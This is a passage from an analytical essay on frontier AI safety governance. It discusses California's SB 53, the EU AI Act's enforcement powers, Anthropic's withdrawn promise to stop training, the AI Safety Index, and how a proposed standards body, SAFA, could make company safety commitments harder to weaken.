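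Anthropic has also given up business to keep a limit on how customers use its models, but it may not be able to check whether they comply. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions because it was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost a contract as a result. When journalists later asked about a deadly strike in the US campaign against Iran, Amodei conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the company's system, though he maintained that the use had not crossed Anthropic's red lines.

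### What changed when promises became law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turned part of this voluntary system into law. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any important change within 30 days. They must also report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), examines California's AI safety law about a year after it passed. It explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices but gives government bodies a role in verifying their claims. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Shortly before the report appeared or since then, one of its authors moved to Anthropic, another moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law, and one of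 its advisers moved to OpenAI.

So far, the law has most clearly affected what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. A company that breaks its framework now risks a fine as well as criticism.

SB 53 doesn't prevent a company from weakening its framework. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to stop less than two months after the law took effect. It also keeps a separate compliance framework to meet its legal duties, so its more ambitious promises can remain voluntary. Other companies could do the same, and would then have a reason to put as little as possible in the document that a court can enforce.

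Singer and colleagues think California still has to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure the state learns enough about serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack, which California's reporting rule apparently didn't cover, supports their second point. They also leave open how detailed the frameworks should be and which companies the law should cover.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whether or not they have promised to. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. Companies that sign it give the European Commission their safety framework and reports on their models, including material they don't publish, so the Commission relies less on public documents than Wang and colleagues did. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the act still applies to it.

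Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, that is $600 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

The Commission does not appear to have fined any AI developer under these powers by early December, so there is still little evidence that European law changes conduct. The AI Act's main advantage over a voluntary promise is that developers can't rewrite it the way Anthropic rewrote its own policy in February.

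### What common standards could repair

SAFA could fix several problems in this record without any power to punish. Many promises were too vague to check. Wang and colleagues' two scorers disagreed about 117 of 480 answers, largely because of the wording, and the team questioned whether a general promise to protect privacy or children meant much. They recommend precise promises, suited to each company's business, with public evidence that the company has kept them. A joint body could write one definition of a dangerous capability and one reporting form, so that outsiders could compare OpenAI with Google.

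It could also help with the uncertainty that Anthropic describes. Common standards can settle in advance what a company must do when biology tests give ambiguous results, though they can't make the tests more accurate. For example, they could require the stricter safeguards for a model that passes every quick test until a longer study shows that it doesn't need them.

SAFA might make some weakened promises effective again. Anthropic will match its competitors' protections if it has strong evidence that all of them are safe, but its evidence now comes mostly from their public documents. Inspectors who could examine every member would provide better evidence, but not about developers outside SAFA, and one unsafe competitor near the frontier is enough to make the promise lapse.

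Better standards wouldn't have made the companies that signed the Seoul commitments publish frameworks they didn't want to write, or kept Anthropic to its original promise. Anthropic understood that promise and decided that keeping it might require giving up too much.

Bad publicity doesn't seem to have been much of a penalty. Between the two editions of the AI Safety Index, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop, and the reviewers criticised it. But its overall score fell by only 0.01, it stayed in first place, and its safety framework grade rose from C+ to B−. The reviewers may have thought that the new risk reports and outside reviews made up for the loss. Even so, these ratings would give a company little reason to fear withdrawing a promise.

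Some people expect more from self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the White House accord in many ways a positive step, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the index was already influencing discussions inside companies. Publicity may well improve practices that are easy for companies to adopt, but the record gives much less reason to think it can make them keep a promise if doing so would mean losing their lead.

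SAFA's founders could use the membership terms to make it harder for members to weaken their safety frameworks. A member that wanted to do so might have to give 90 days' notice, explain the change to outside reviewers and lose its certificate if they weren't satisfied. Those terms would have required a review of Anthropic's May 2025 change before it took effect. They would carry less antitrust risk if they covered testing, security and reporting than if they punished a member for resuming training. SAFA would therefore have the most trouble enforcing the promise to stop training, which is also the one companies have found hardest to keep.
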